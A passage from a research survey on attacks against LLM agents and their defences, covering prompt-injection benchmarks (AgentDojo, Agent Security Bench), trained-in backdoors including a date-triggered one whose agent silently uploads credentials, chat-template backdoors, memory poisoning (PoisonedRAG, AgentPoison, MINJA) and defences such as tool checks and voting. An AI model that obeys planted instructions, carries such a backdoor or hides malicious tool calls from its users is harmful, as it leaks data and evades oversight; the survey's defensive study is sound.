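Other researchers can also add tasks, attacks and defences to AgentDojo. Debenedetti and colleagues argued that a fixed set of attacks is unsatisfactory because it is easy to build a defence against any particular one. In their tests, three simple or previously published phrasings succeeded against GPT-4o in 4 to 6% of cases, so a benchmark limited to them would have made the model look safe. A message that posed as an urgent note from the user succeeded in about half.

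Researchers still use AgentDojo. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran it on 13 models from six providers, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that it has more than 900 combinations. *StepGuard* (2026) also uses a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which has longer tasks and some helpful third-party instructions. An agent whose defence is to ignore all third-party instructions would therefore fail some legitimate tasks.

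### One case, two scores

In a case that combines two of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to pay December's bill, which is in a text file. An attacker has added an instruction to the file telling the agent to send as much money as possible to another account. The agent reads the file and can then make payments in the mock bank.

When the run ends, two short programs inspect the state of the bank. The first checks whether the agent paid the right amount to the right company, and the second checks whether money went to the attacker. Neither relies on the agent's account of what it did. Together, the checks distinguish four main outcomes.

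| What the agent did | User's task | Attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Paid the bill only | Achieved | Not achieved |
| Paid the bill and the attacker | Not counted, because of the side effect | Achieved |
| Paid only the attacker | Not achieved | Achieved |
| Misread the file and paid nobody | Not achieved | Not achieved |

Utility under attack is the share of cases with the first outcome, and the targeted attack success rate is the combined share of the second and third. Debenedetti and colleagues also run each user task without planted text to measure benign utility, or how much the agent can do when not under attack. If they reported only the attack success rate, an agent that paid the bill and ignored the attacker would get the same score as one that could not read the file.

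### Low attack rates from agents that fail

That confusion arose in practice. Cohere's Command-R+ had the lowest attack success rate of the ten models in the original AgentDojo results.

| Model | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 0.95% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
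| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |

The attacker succeeded against Command-R+ in 6 of the 629 cases, and the user got the right result in 158. In at least 465 cases, neither got what they wanted. The attacker's task, like the user's, requires the agent to choose tools and fill in parameters, so a model that does this badly will fail at both.

Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and thought the likely reason was that weaker models often fail to carry out the attacker's instructions. But Claude 3 Opus was nearly as capable as GPT-4o and attacks on it succeeded only about a quarter as often, so some of its resistance must have come from something other than incompetence.

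Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) found a more extreme case in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*. They tested 13 models in ten scenarios, with attacks on the user's prompt, tool responses, memory and system prompt. Mixtral-8x7B had the lowest average attack success rate, 19%, but completed none of its tasks even without an attack. The benchmark's best-known figure, 84.3%, is the average for an attack that combined several methods. The average across all attack types was 46.9%, and the lowest was 7.9%, for memory poisoning alone. These rates assume that the attacker has already added a malicious tool to the agent's toolkit, and an attack counts as successful when the agent uses that tool.

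To stop useless agents from ranking as secure, Zhang and colleagues combined the two measures in a score called net resilient performance:

$$\text{NRP} = \text{PNA} \times (1 - \text{ASR})$$

PNA is the share of tasks the agent completes when it is not under attack, and ASR is the attack success rate. Mixtral scores zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes first with $1.00 \times (1 - 0.564) = 0.436$, although more than half of the attacks on it succeeded. The score corrects one error but introduces another, because it cannot distinguish a capable agent that is easily misled from a resistant one that often fails at its tasks. AgentDojo's separate scores are more informative for somebody deciding whether to give an agent access to a bank account.

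### Few defences for tools

The prompt-based defences of 2022 and 2023 did not transfer well to agents. In Agent Security Bench, delimiters reduced the average success rate of indirect injection only from 28% to 25%, and repeating the user's instruction after the tool's response (prompt sandwiching) had no effect. But in AgentDojo, repetition roughly halved the success rate against GPT-4o. Debenedetti and colleagues doubted that it would withstand an attacker who planned for it, and later tests supported their doubt.

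The most effective defence tested had the agent choose the tools it would need before reading any outside content, then removed its access to the rest. Later permission systems similarly use controls outside the model to restrict an agent. With this defence, an agent asked to summarise emails would keep the tool that reads mail and lose the one that sends it. Restricting tools in this way cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. It fails when the agent must read one result before it knows which tool comes next, or when the task's own tools are enough for the attack, as they were in 17% of the test cases. Paying the bill, for example, requires the payment tool, which the attack can also use.

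In a March 2025 survey, Yu and colleagues still found few defences for tools and named only two systems. GuardAgent checks an agent's plans by running guardrail code, and AgentGuard looks for unsafe sequences of tool use and generates constraints to prevent them. The survey classifies some related work, including prompt injection filters, under the agent's brain rather than its tools, which partly explains the shortage. But both systems check only what the agent intends to do with its tools, so the agent must still trust whatever a third-party tool returns.

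## From 2024: hidden triggers trained into the model

An attacker can create a backdoor by adding training examples that pair a chosen trigger with a chosen behaviour, so that the trained model produces the behaviour when the trigger appears. The pairing is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to compute every reply. Deleting planted text from the context window usually stops an attack that depends on that text, but it does not remove a backdoor. The trigger can be an everyday word such as "sneakers", which a filter for planted instructions would miss because it contains no instruction.

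Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, write the attacker's two aims as one rule for the finished agent:

$$\pi_{\theta'}(o) = \begin{cases} \pi^{\dagger}(o) & \text{if } t \in o \\ \pi^{\star}(o) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $o$ is what the agent observes, $t$ is the trigger, $\theta'$ is the set of weights after the attack, $\pi^{\dagger}$ is the malicious behaviour and $\pi^{\star}$ is the normal one. The attacker wants the top line to hold whenever the trigger appears and the bottom line to hold otherwise. A test set without the trigger measures only the bottom line, so a backdoored agent can score as well as a clean one, however harmful its triggered behaviour is.

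### Changing the purchase or only the steps before it

*Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can corrupt any of the steps an agent works through, whereas with a chatbot the attacker can corrupt only the answer. The paper distinguishes backdoors that change what the agent finally does from backdoors that alter only its reasoning and tool calls and leave the final result correct.

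An attacker who wants a shopping agent to favour Adidas could change its purchases using a trigger in either the customer's query or an observation. In the first case, when a customer asks for sneakers, the agent searches only for Adidas ones. In the second, the agent searches normally, but if the results include Adidas sneakers, it buys a pair even when another brand would suit the customer better.

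If the customer also wants a product description translated, an agent with corrupted reasoning translates it correctly and buys the right shoes, but always uses the attacker's chosen translation service, whose owner can then read the text. Yang and colleagues tested this kind of backdoor on translation requests. It made the agent more likely to call their chosen tool, and the agent still completed about as many tasks as before.

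The shopping attacks used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, fine-tuned on a mixture that included about 350 clean shopping examples. Five poisoned examples produced the attacker's behaviour in 37% of sneaker queries, and 40 produced it in all of them. When the trigger was in the search results instead, 40 poisoned examples produced the behaviour 78% of the time, while a clean model chose Adidas 9% of the time. The trigger was evidently harder to learn there than in a short query. In both attacks, ordinary customers set off the backdoor by shopping for shoes, so the attacker doesn't have to be present.

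Later triggers are harder to recognise. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a shift from odd strings of characters to phrases that read naturally, and *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which the trigger is a set of short strings spread over a conversation, or fine-tuning the model. *DemonAgent* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) splits the malicious code into fragments hidden in several tools, so that it runs only after the agent has called those tools in the right order. Retraining the model would not remove these fragments or triggers in retrieved memories, because both are stored outside the weights.

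### BadAgent, and why clean training does not help much

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *BadAgent*, tried to train the backdoor out of three open models of 6 to 13 billion parameters. They had fine-tuned the models for operating-system commands, web navigation and online shopping, poisoning half of the fine-tuning data. The attacker either types the trigger into the agent (the active attack) or leaves it in a web page or product listing for the agent to read (the passive attack).

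The attacks succeeded in 85 to 100% of triggered cases, depending on the model, task and fine-tuning method, and the agents never performed the malicious operation on clean inputs. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned backdoored agents for two of the tasks on separate clean data. Attack success stayed between 90 and 100%, even when they retrained the layers the attack had changed. This is probably because clean examples never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change how the model responds to it.

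Boisvert and colleagues got similar results on two harder agent benchmarks. After fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples, attack success was still above 90% on τ-Bench, which tests tool use, and 100% on WebArena, which tests web navigation. They also tried reinforcement learning with a reward for completing the task, which raised task success from 35% to 45% but left attack success at about 99.7%. The agent could leak a user's data and still finish the job, so leaking did not lower its reward.

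The backdoors in the tests with clean examples may have been harder to remove because the researchers had poisoned a quarter or half of the original training data, compared with only 5% in the reinforcement learning test. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a specialised form of adversarial training that removed backdoors more effectively than ordinary safety training, without knowledge of the trigger.

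### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, to test whether an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Researchers had assumed so, which made the attack seem impractical for larger models because they train on more text. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger and then gibberish, and a successful backdoor made the model write gibberish after the trigger.

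One hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the poisoned share was

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680 \text{ tokens}}{260 \text{ billion tokens}} \approx 0.00016\%$$

At 0.1%, the attacker would have needed roughly 155,000 such documents. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data.

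The result changed how researchers measure the threat, but its scope is narrow. The backdoor made the model write gibberish, which is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language.

Earlier work left open whether an agent's more complicated behaviour would require more examples. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, September 2026) addressed this with two Qwen3 models. The agents worked normally until the system date reached 2026, then added to the requested tool call a command that uploaded the user's credentials. The idea came from Hubinger and colleagues' "sleeper agents" of 2024, models that wrote harmful text when the prompt stated a certain year. The new backdoor fired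 on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and in the main test the agent's reply never mentioned the upload. The researchers had inserted the malicious call into ordinary conversations and left the original replies unchanged. The model therefore learned from replies that did not mention the call, with no separate training to conceal it.

In 161 training runs, the smaller model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples and usually learned it from about 1,000 or more, whatever their share of the data. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, however, most of the backdoored models also showed the behaviour without the trigger, which makes them easy to detect. An attacker therefore also needs enough clean data to hide the backdoor.

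Boisvert and colleagues needed fewer poisoned examples to train in a different behaviour. Among 4,000 records of an agent using tools, 40 poisoned ones had no effect, 80 produced the leak in 1% of tasks and 100 produced it in 97%. The threshold varies, but in all these experiments it was between dozens and about a thousand examples.

### Poisoning the place where agents learn

An attacker may be able to poison training data without direct access to it. Developers often have a strong "teacher" model work on websites or with tools, record what it does, and fine-tune a cheaper "student" on the records. Boisvert and colleagues planted an injection in the teacher's environment. The teacher sometimes obeyed it, and the student was then fine-tuned on records that included those cases. With 5% of the records poisoned, the student followed the same injection in every τ-Bench task, up from 17% before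 fine-tuning. On WebArena, the rate rose from 41% to 92%.

Screening the records helped only partly. The best of four guardrail models caught 69% of the 1,242 poisoned web records with no false alarms, but more than 370 remained. In the researchers' earlier tests, 225 had been enough for the attack to start working.

### Adapters and chat templates

Many people customise an open model with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour without replacing the original weights. Adapters take little compute to train and are easy to share, but they can carry a backdoor. Pallakonda and colleagues used an adapter to install their backdoor.

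*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that requires no training. A chat template is the short program that wraps each message in role tags before the model processes it. In GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, the template is stored in the same file as the weights. An attacker can edit the template to add a hidden system instruction whenever the user's message contains a chosen phrase, then republish the file. The weights are unchanged, so the attack is a triggered prompt injection delivered with the model. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack.

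Across 18 models, the trigger reduced average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15%, while accuracy without it was almost unchanged. On AgentDojo, two of three models carried out the attacker's task in 61% and 69% of triggered cases. The third did so in 19%, partly because it often ran out of space while reasoning. Putting delimiters around tool outputs made no measurable difference because the hidden instruction wasn't in those outputs. In a small demonstration, a shopping agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server in all four triggered trials and then completed the purchase as usual.

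### Can attackers reach the training data?

Kim and colleagues regard model poisoning, like memory poisoning, as severe but "less practical" than attacks from outside. This is reasonable for a firm that rents a model from a large developer, since a stranger cannot edit the weights. It is much less convincing for open-weight models, because an attacker can download the weights, alter them and supply the poisoned model to others.

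Fogel and colleagues report that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories by April 2026. The original developers typically release full-size weights, and volunteers produce the compressed versions that most people run. Users often take a high download count as a sign of safety. The site's automated scans did not flag the poisoned templates.

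Large developers also train on text that strangers can edit. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. That would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training set, and far more than 250 documents. But Souly and colleagues inserted their documents directly, so their experiment does not show that such text would get past a developer's data filters, and they state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. The evidence for the danger is therefore stronger for shared models and fine-tunes than for the leading commercial models.

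### Looking for backdoors in 2026

Defences have received less testing than attacks. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents and found 660 claimed links between a safeguard and an attack. Researchers had directly tested only 278 of them. For backdoors, Pallakonda and colleagues confirmed that ordinary safety and bias benchmarks do not separate poisoned models from clean ones; more specialised methods do better.

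| Method | What the defender needs | Result | Main weakness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every tool call before it runs | The calls | Flagged all malicious calls and 1.73% of legitimate ones | Every malicious call was the same | Pallakonda and colleagues |
| Run the model without the trigger, with very random output | The weights | The malicious call appeared in 2 to 4% of outputs, and never in a clean model's | The defender must recognise the call | Pallakonda and colleagues |
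| Compare the weights with those of a clean fine-tune | The base model and the training recipe | The largest shift was 1.5 to 2.2 times as big in the poisoned model | A publisher can misstate the recipe | Pallakonda and colleagues |
| Watch the Weights, which looks for unusual internal activity | The weights and a sample of normal tasks | Flagged all attacks, but also 97 to 100% of harmless tasks | The sample must closely match real use | Boisvert and colleagues |
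| Microsoft's trigger scanner | The weights | Found 36 of 41 poisoned models, with no false alarms on 13 clean ones | Mainly finds fixed triggers | *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* |

Microsoft's scanner gets the model to reproduce poisoned examples it memorised in training, then looks for strings that recur in them. It might miss triggers that have no fixed wording, such as a date or a topic.

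Studies conflict on whether defenders can set off a backdoor with a phrase close to the real trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative words also released harmful behaviour. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the detector found phrases close to a sleeper-agent model's trigger, but none of them set off the backdoor. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuned models also mostly did not respond to similar phrases. How closely a phrase must match the trigger probably depends on how the attacker trained the backdoor, so a scanner that relies on seeing the bad behaviour could pass a poisoned model.

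Other researchers examine the model's internal activity. In models with a harmless backdoor that switches their language, *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. Some of those features did not control the switch, so disabling them might not remove the backdoor. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that the trigger's signal passed through the middle of the network in a form that language detectors still classified as English. A defender who monitored that part of the network for the expected output would miss the signal. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026) instead looks for the trigger in the fine-tuned model's weights.

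Checking tool calls is the most practical of these methods for someone who only runs an agent, because it doesn't require access to the weights or knowledge of the trigger. But it works best when the call looks dangerous, such as an upload of credentials. A monitor would probably not flag a purchase by Yang's backdoored shopping agent, because the customer asked for sneakers and the agent buys sneakers.

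## 2024 to early 2025: planted and stolen memories

To put a backdoor in a model's weights, an attacker needs access to the training data or the file that users download. An attacker can also change what an agent does by adding text to its memory, which requires no training. From early 2024, researchers studied how little text an attacker needs and who can add it. Much of the early work tested retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program looks up passages in a document collection and gives them to the model with the question. Many agents search their long-term memory the same way, so the attacks apply to them too.

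### Retrieval by similarity

A small model called an encoder turns each stored text into a vector, or list of numbers, known as an embedding. Texts with related meanings get similar vectors. When a request arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector as well, and the program compares the two, often by cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(q,t) = \frac{q \cdot t}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert t \rVert}$$

The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The program copies the $k$ most similar texts into the context window without checking who wrote them or whether they are true.

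This example uses embeddings with two numbers, though real ones usually have hundreds. Suppose an employee asks the invoice agent which account to use for a supplier called Northgate, and the encoder turns the question into (0.6, 0.8). The memory returns the two closest entries, so $k = 2$. An attacker has added the last entry in the table.

| Entry | Vector | Similarity | Rank before | Rank after |
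|---|---|---|---|---|
| We pay Northgate on the last Friday of the month | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.96 | 1 | 2 |
| Northgate's account number ends in 41 | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.94 | 2 | 3 |
| Northgate bills in euros | (0.00, 1.00) | 0.80 | 3 | 4 |
| The accounts program rejects invoices without a tax number | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.60 | 4 | 5 |
| Which account do we use for Northgate? The one ending in 77 | (0.50, 0.87) | 0.99 | – | 1 |

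Before the attack, the model reads the payment date and the correct account number. Afterwards, it reads the false number and the payment date. The correct number is still in memory, but it now ranks third, so the model does not see it.

### PoisonedRAG: two conditions for a planted text

The false entry ranks first because it repeats the question, and it does harm because it also contains an answer. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, derived these two requirements from the attacker's goal. (The lead author is not the Zou of the 2023 suffix attack.) The attacker adds a set of texts $\Gamma$ to a collection $D$ so that the model answers question $Q$ with a chosen answer $R$:

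$$\text{LLM}\big(Q;\ \mathcal{E}(Q; D \cup \Gamma)\big) = R$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of $k$ retrieved texts. The retrieval condition is that the planted text $P$ must be in this set, since otherwise it cannot influence the answer. $P$ must then lead the model to answer $R$. The attacker cannot see which other texts will be retrieved with $P$, so Zou and colleagues use a simpler generation condition, which requires the model to answer $R$ when $P$ is the only text it is given. The retrieval condition is necessary, but the generation condition is more of a rule of thumb. A text that misleads the model by itself will probably also do so alongside other texts, but several texts might mislead it only in combination.

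The conditions can conflict. A copy of the question is easy to retrieve but contains no answer, while a convincing false statement may not resemble the question closely enough to be retrieved. The researchers therefore joined the question to a false statement written by GPT-4, which needed fewer than three attempts on average. They didn't need access to the retriever, the answering model or the rest of the collection.

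They planted five texts for each of 100 questions in a collection of 2.7 million. The results below are for PaLM 2.

| Planted text | Planted share of retrieved texts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100% | 3% |
| False statement only | 48% | 69% |
| Both | 96% | 97% |

On a second set of questions, the false statement succeeded every time on its own, because it was similar enough to the question for the system to retrieve it.

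These systems retrieved five texts per question, the same number the attacker had planted, so the model usually saw little besides the planted texts. The attack succeeded less often when the systems retrieved more texts. It also succeeded less often, 52 to 72% of the time, against an agent that wrote its own searches, perhaps because those searches did not match the questions the attacker had prepared for.

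One defence is to rewrite the question before searching, so that it no longer matches the planted copy. When GPT-4 did this, the attack's success rate fell only from 97% to 87% on one set of questions, and by 6 and 12 percentage points on two others. A good paraphrase keeps the meaning, so its vector stays close to the original's. Zou and colleagues also tried filtering by perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, but this works badly against fluent text that a language model wrote.

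### AgentPoison: a trigger for the retriever

PoisonedRAG requires new texts for every question. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) instead plants a few entries that the agent retrieves whenever a request includes a trigger, whatever else the request contains. The effect resembles a backdoor in the model's weights, but the harmful behaviour comes from the stored entries.

If each request is a point in space, ordinary requests form clusters. Chen and colleagues searched for a short trigger that moves any request into an empty region, where their planted entries are the nearest neighbours. The search minimises $L_{\text{uni}} + \lambda L_{\text{cpt}}$, where

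$$L_{\text{uni}}(x) = -\frac{1}{N\,|\mathcal{Q}|}\sum_{n}\sum_{q} \lVert E(q \oplus x) - c_n \rVert, \qquad L_{\text{cpt}}(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Q}|}\sum_{q} \lVert E(q \oplus x) - \bar{E}(x) \rVert$$

Here $E(q \oplus x)$ is the embedding of request $q$ with trigger $x$ inserted, $c_n$ is the centre of one of the $N$ clusters of ordinary requests, and $\bar{E}(x)$ is the average embedding of the triggered requests in the sample $\mathcal{Q}$. The first term, uniqueness, pushes triggered requests away from ordinary ones, and the second, compactness, pulls them together so that a few planted entries are close to all of them. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The search also favours triggers that read naturally and that make the model likely to take the attacker's chosen action. Like the suffix search, it uses gradients to choose replacement tokens. The search needs the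 encoder's weights, but many triggers also worked with other encoders.

The researchers attacked three existing agents. These results are for GPT-3.5 with one of two types of retriever.

| Agent | Entries in memory | Planted entries | Retrieved only planted entries | Harmful outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Driver (driving) | 23,000 | 20 | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| ReAct (answering questions) | 10,000 | 4 | 65.5% | 58.6% |
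| EHRAgent (patient records) | about 700 | 2 | 98.9% | 58.3% |

For the driving agent, a harmful outcome was a collision after a sudden stop. Accuracy on requests without the trigger fell by at most one percentage point.

AgentPoison's abstract reports an average attack success rate above 80% and a poisoning rate below 0.1%. The 80% figure matches the average rate at which planted entries were retrieved; the average for harmful outcomes was 63%. The poisoning rate is right for two of the agents, but another had two poisoned entries in about 700, which is nearly 0.3%. Even 63% probably overstates the attack's effect. In one test with Llama 3, an older method called BadChain filled the question-answering agent's retrieval results with planted entries only 1.2% of the time and never produced the intended action, yet it scored 45% on harmful outcomes. AgentPoison scored 72.5% in the same test.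 The agent got about half of these questions wrong without any attack, so many of the counted successes may have been its own mistakes.

Rephrasing requests did little to stop the attack. The rate of harmful outcomes fell from 57% to 50% for the driving agent and rose slightly for the question-answering one. In practice, the attack's main weakness is that the attacker must be able to write to the memory and also get the trigger into somebody else's request.

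### MINJA: poisoning a memory by asking questions

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed both requirements in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. In their attack, MINJA, the attacker is an ordinary user who can only send requests and read the replies. MINJA exploits agents that save each request with the reasoning they used to answer it, then use similar past cases as worked examples. It also assumes that all users share one memory.

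Suppose the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data. The attacker asks an ordinary question about A and adds the false claim that A's data is now under B's name. The agent believes it, looks up B and saves the case. The attacker then asks similar questions with shorter and shorter versions of the claim. Each time, the agent retrieves the earlier cases and imitates their reasoning, so it needs less prompting. Eventually the attacker can leave the claim out, and the agent saves an ordinary question about A followed by reasoning that leads to B. When a clinician later asks about A, the agent retrieves this case, follows it and returns B's data.

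The saved question meets the retrieval condition, and the saved reasoning, which the agent wrote itself, meets the generation condition. Some agents save only cases that the user found satisfactory, which offers little protection here because the attacker is the user judging them.

Dong and colleagues tested agents that handle medical records, online shopping and exam questions. On average, the agents produced the malicious reasoning in response to 98.2% of the attack requests and 76.8% of later questions about the victim. The second rate ranged from 57% on one set of medical records to 99% for the shopping agent with GPT-4o. It measures how often the agent's reasoning followed the attacker's plan, not how often a patient or customer was harmed.

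The memories in these tests started empty or nearly empty. When the researchers raised the number of other users' requests from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on those medical records fell from 69% to 31%. The rate was still 89% on a second medical dataset and 98% in the shop. The researchers suggest that questions in the first dataset are short and similar from patient to patient, so legitimate cases crowd out the planted ones.

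Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, found a much larger effect. When they started the memory with six legitimate cases, two of them about the victim, the attack's success rate fell from 62% to under 7% against GPT-4o-mini and from 53% to zero against a small Llama model. Increasing the number of attack requests from two to four made little difference. When the agent also retrieved ten cases instead of three, success rose to 38% and 27%, because almost everything in the small memory, including the planted cases, then entered the context.

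Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be much harder in a real hospital system with millions of records. Their evidence is limited, because they used one pair of patients and their agent measured similarity by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into another, not by embeddings. The two studies together suggest that the total size of the memory matters less than how many true entries resemble the question about the victim, which may be dozens for a long-standing patient but almost none for a new one. *SMSR* (2026), a later defence, formally bounds this dilution effect.

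In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) argue that AgentPoison and MINJA both still need access to the memory or the agent. They focus instead on emails and other content that an agent reads in its normal work.

### Getting private entries out

Stealing a memory through the agent involves the same two steps as poisoning it. The attacker's request must retrieve a private entry, and the model must then repeat it. Yu and colleagues describe RAG-Thief as repeatedly refining an anchor query and an adversarial command, which together form a jailbreak prompt. A single request exposes at most $k$ entries, so stealing the whole collection takes many requests that reach different parts of it. Researchers measure the theft by the share of stored passages recovered and by how close the stolen text is in meaning to the original.

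The shared memory that MINJA exploits would also expose one user's data to another. A case saved from a clinician's session may contain a patient's identifier and the clinician's question about that patient. If the agent retrieves that case as an example for another user, that user could try to make the model print it. An agent with a mail tool could also send it elsewhere.

In membership inference, the attacker already has a piece of text and wants to know whether the agent's memory contains it. The simplest approach is to show the agent the text and ask whether it appears in the retrieved material. A "yes" alone can be damaging, for example by confirming that a named person is a patient at a clinic.

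Attackers who steal an agent's embeddings can recover the original text without talking to the agent, so letting an outside company store only the vectors may still expose private information. Yu and colleagues cite two ways of doing this. Morris and colleagues start with a guess at the text, compare its embedding with the stolen one and revise the guess repeatedly to bring the two closer. Li and colleagues use a model that generates the text from the vector. A vector that preserves enough meaning for accurate retrieval may therefore preserve enough to reveal private information. *SMSR* notes that OWASP, an organisation that publishes lists of common software security risks, includes both this kind of attack, called embedding inversion, and the poisoning of retrieved content under "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses" in its 2025 list for language model applications.

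Most of the defences that Yu and colleagues describe change the query. In one, a language model rewrites the query to remove parts that might expose private data. Another puts the query inside a template that tells the answering model to ignore direct requests for the database's contents. Both depend on a model recognising an attempt to extract data, and neither helps once someone has stolen the vectors. Giving each user a separate memory would prevent theft between users however they phrased their requests, unless the thief took over another user's account. But with separate memories, the agent could no longer learn from one user's cases to help another.

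### Misusing the conversation itself

Short-term memory is vulnerable in a different way, because the user fills it during the session. Russinovich and colleagues' Crescendo attack begins with harmless questions related to a forbidden task and gradually moves towards it. Because the model's earlier answers are part of its input, each new request looks like a small step from something it has already answered. Agarwal and colleagues needed only two turns. They sent an attack prompt with an ordinary query in the first, then challenged the answer, added some flattery and repeated the attack prompt in the second.

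Crescendo shows that a filter can approve every message in a jailbreak because the harm comes from the sequence. A defender has to examine the whole conversation so far or the model's reply. Yu and colleagues cite a safety filter that blocks unsafe tokens as the model generates them, and recommend training models on multi-turn adversarial conversations.

Starting a new session clears the conversation, but an agent that learns from its sessions may carry the problem forward. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) describes EvoBreak, an attack that works through several tasks and saved experiences, each of which appears benign on its own. Checking memory entries one at a time can miss such an attack, just as checking messages one at a time can.

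### Filtering by distance and clustering

Query rewriting tries to prevent the agent from retrieving planted text, while other defences inspect what it has retrieved. Yu and colleagues cite one that removes documents whose distance from the query exceeds a threshold. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the data normally varies in each direction.

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) detects planted texts by their resemblance to each other. If an attacker has a language model write five versions of one false statement, the five texts have similar vectors. TrustRAG divides the retrieved texts into two clusters and removes a cluster if it is suspiciously tight and its members also share much of their wording. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) uses a similar filter for the same reason.

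A single planted text has no other planted texts to cluster with, so TrustRAG has a second stage. The model writes down what it already knows about the question, compares this with the retrieved texts and discards conflicting material. The table gives PoisonedRAG's success rates with one planted text on a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model.

| Question set | No defence | Clustering only | Both stages |
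|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 68% | 54% | 13% |
| Natural Questions | 51% | 40% | 11% |
| MS-MARCO | 43% | 44% | 12% |

Most of the protection comes from the second stage, which depends on what the model learned in training. This model could answer 57 to 70% of the questions without retrieving anything. Its training data may well include who runs a famous company, but not Northgate's account number, and an agent's memory consists largely of such private facts.

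Clustering may also work less well on an agent's memory than on a collection of documents. An agent that files invoices every week saves many nearly identical legitimate records, which could look like a planted group. Dong and colleagues found that MINJA's malicious records were so mixed with benign ones in embedding space that a simple similarity filter could not separate them. When AgentPoison works as intended, every retrieved entry is planted, so there is no clean group to compare against.

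### A vote over ten passages

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. The defence does not try to identify the planted text. A planted passage can corrupt the answer drawn from it but cannot affect how the model reads the others. For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a majority vote.

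Suppose the invoice agent retrieves ten passages about Northgate's account. The passages ranked 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 give the right number, 4 and 10 give the number of an old account, now closed, and 6 and 9 give no number. The right number wins by six votes to two. Each planted passage enters the top ten and pushes out the lowest-ranked genuine one. An attacker who only wants the payment to fail will plant passages that give the old number, because it already has two votes.

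| Planted passages | Votes for the right account | Votes for the old account | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | Right account |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | Right account |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | Right account |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | Old account |

With $k'$ planted passages, the right answer is certain to win if its lead among the remaining genuine passages is greater than $k'$. With three planted passages, the lead is $5 - 1 = 4$, which is enough. With four, the lead is $4 - 1 = 3$, and the attacker wins. Six of the ten passages are still genuine, but two of those six don't support the right answer.

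This rule holds whatever the planted passages contain and however well the attacker knows the defence. Xiang and colleagues can therefore prove that an answer would survive any attack with a given number of planted passages, which they call certifying the answer. With one planted passage in ten, they certified correct answers to 71% of multiple-choice questions using a small Mistral model. The model answered 81% correctly when there was no attack.

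Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG counts the keywords in the separate answers, discards the rare ones and has the model write a final answer from the rest. The researchers certified 38% of short answers with this method, and its accuracy without an attack was 71%. The two attacks they tried succeeded at most 15% of the time. The defence took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary retrieval.

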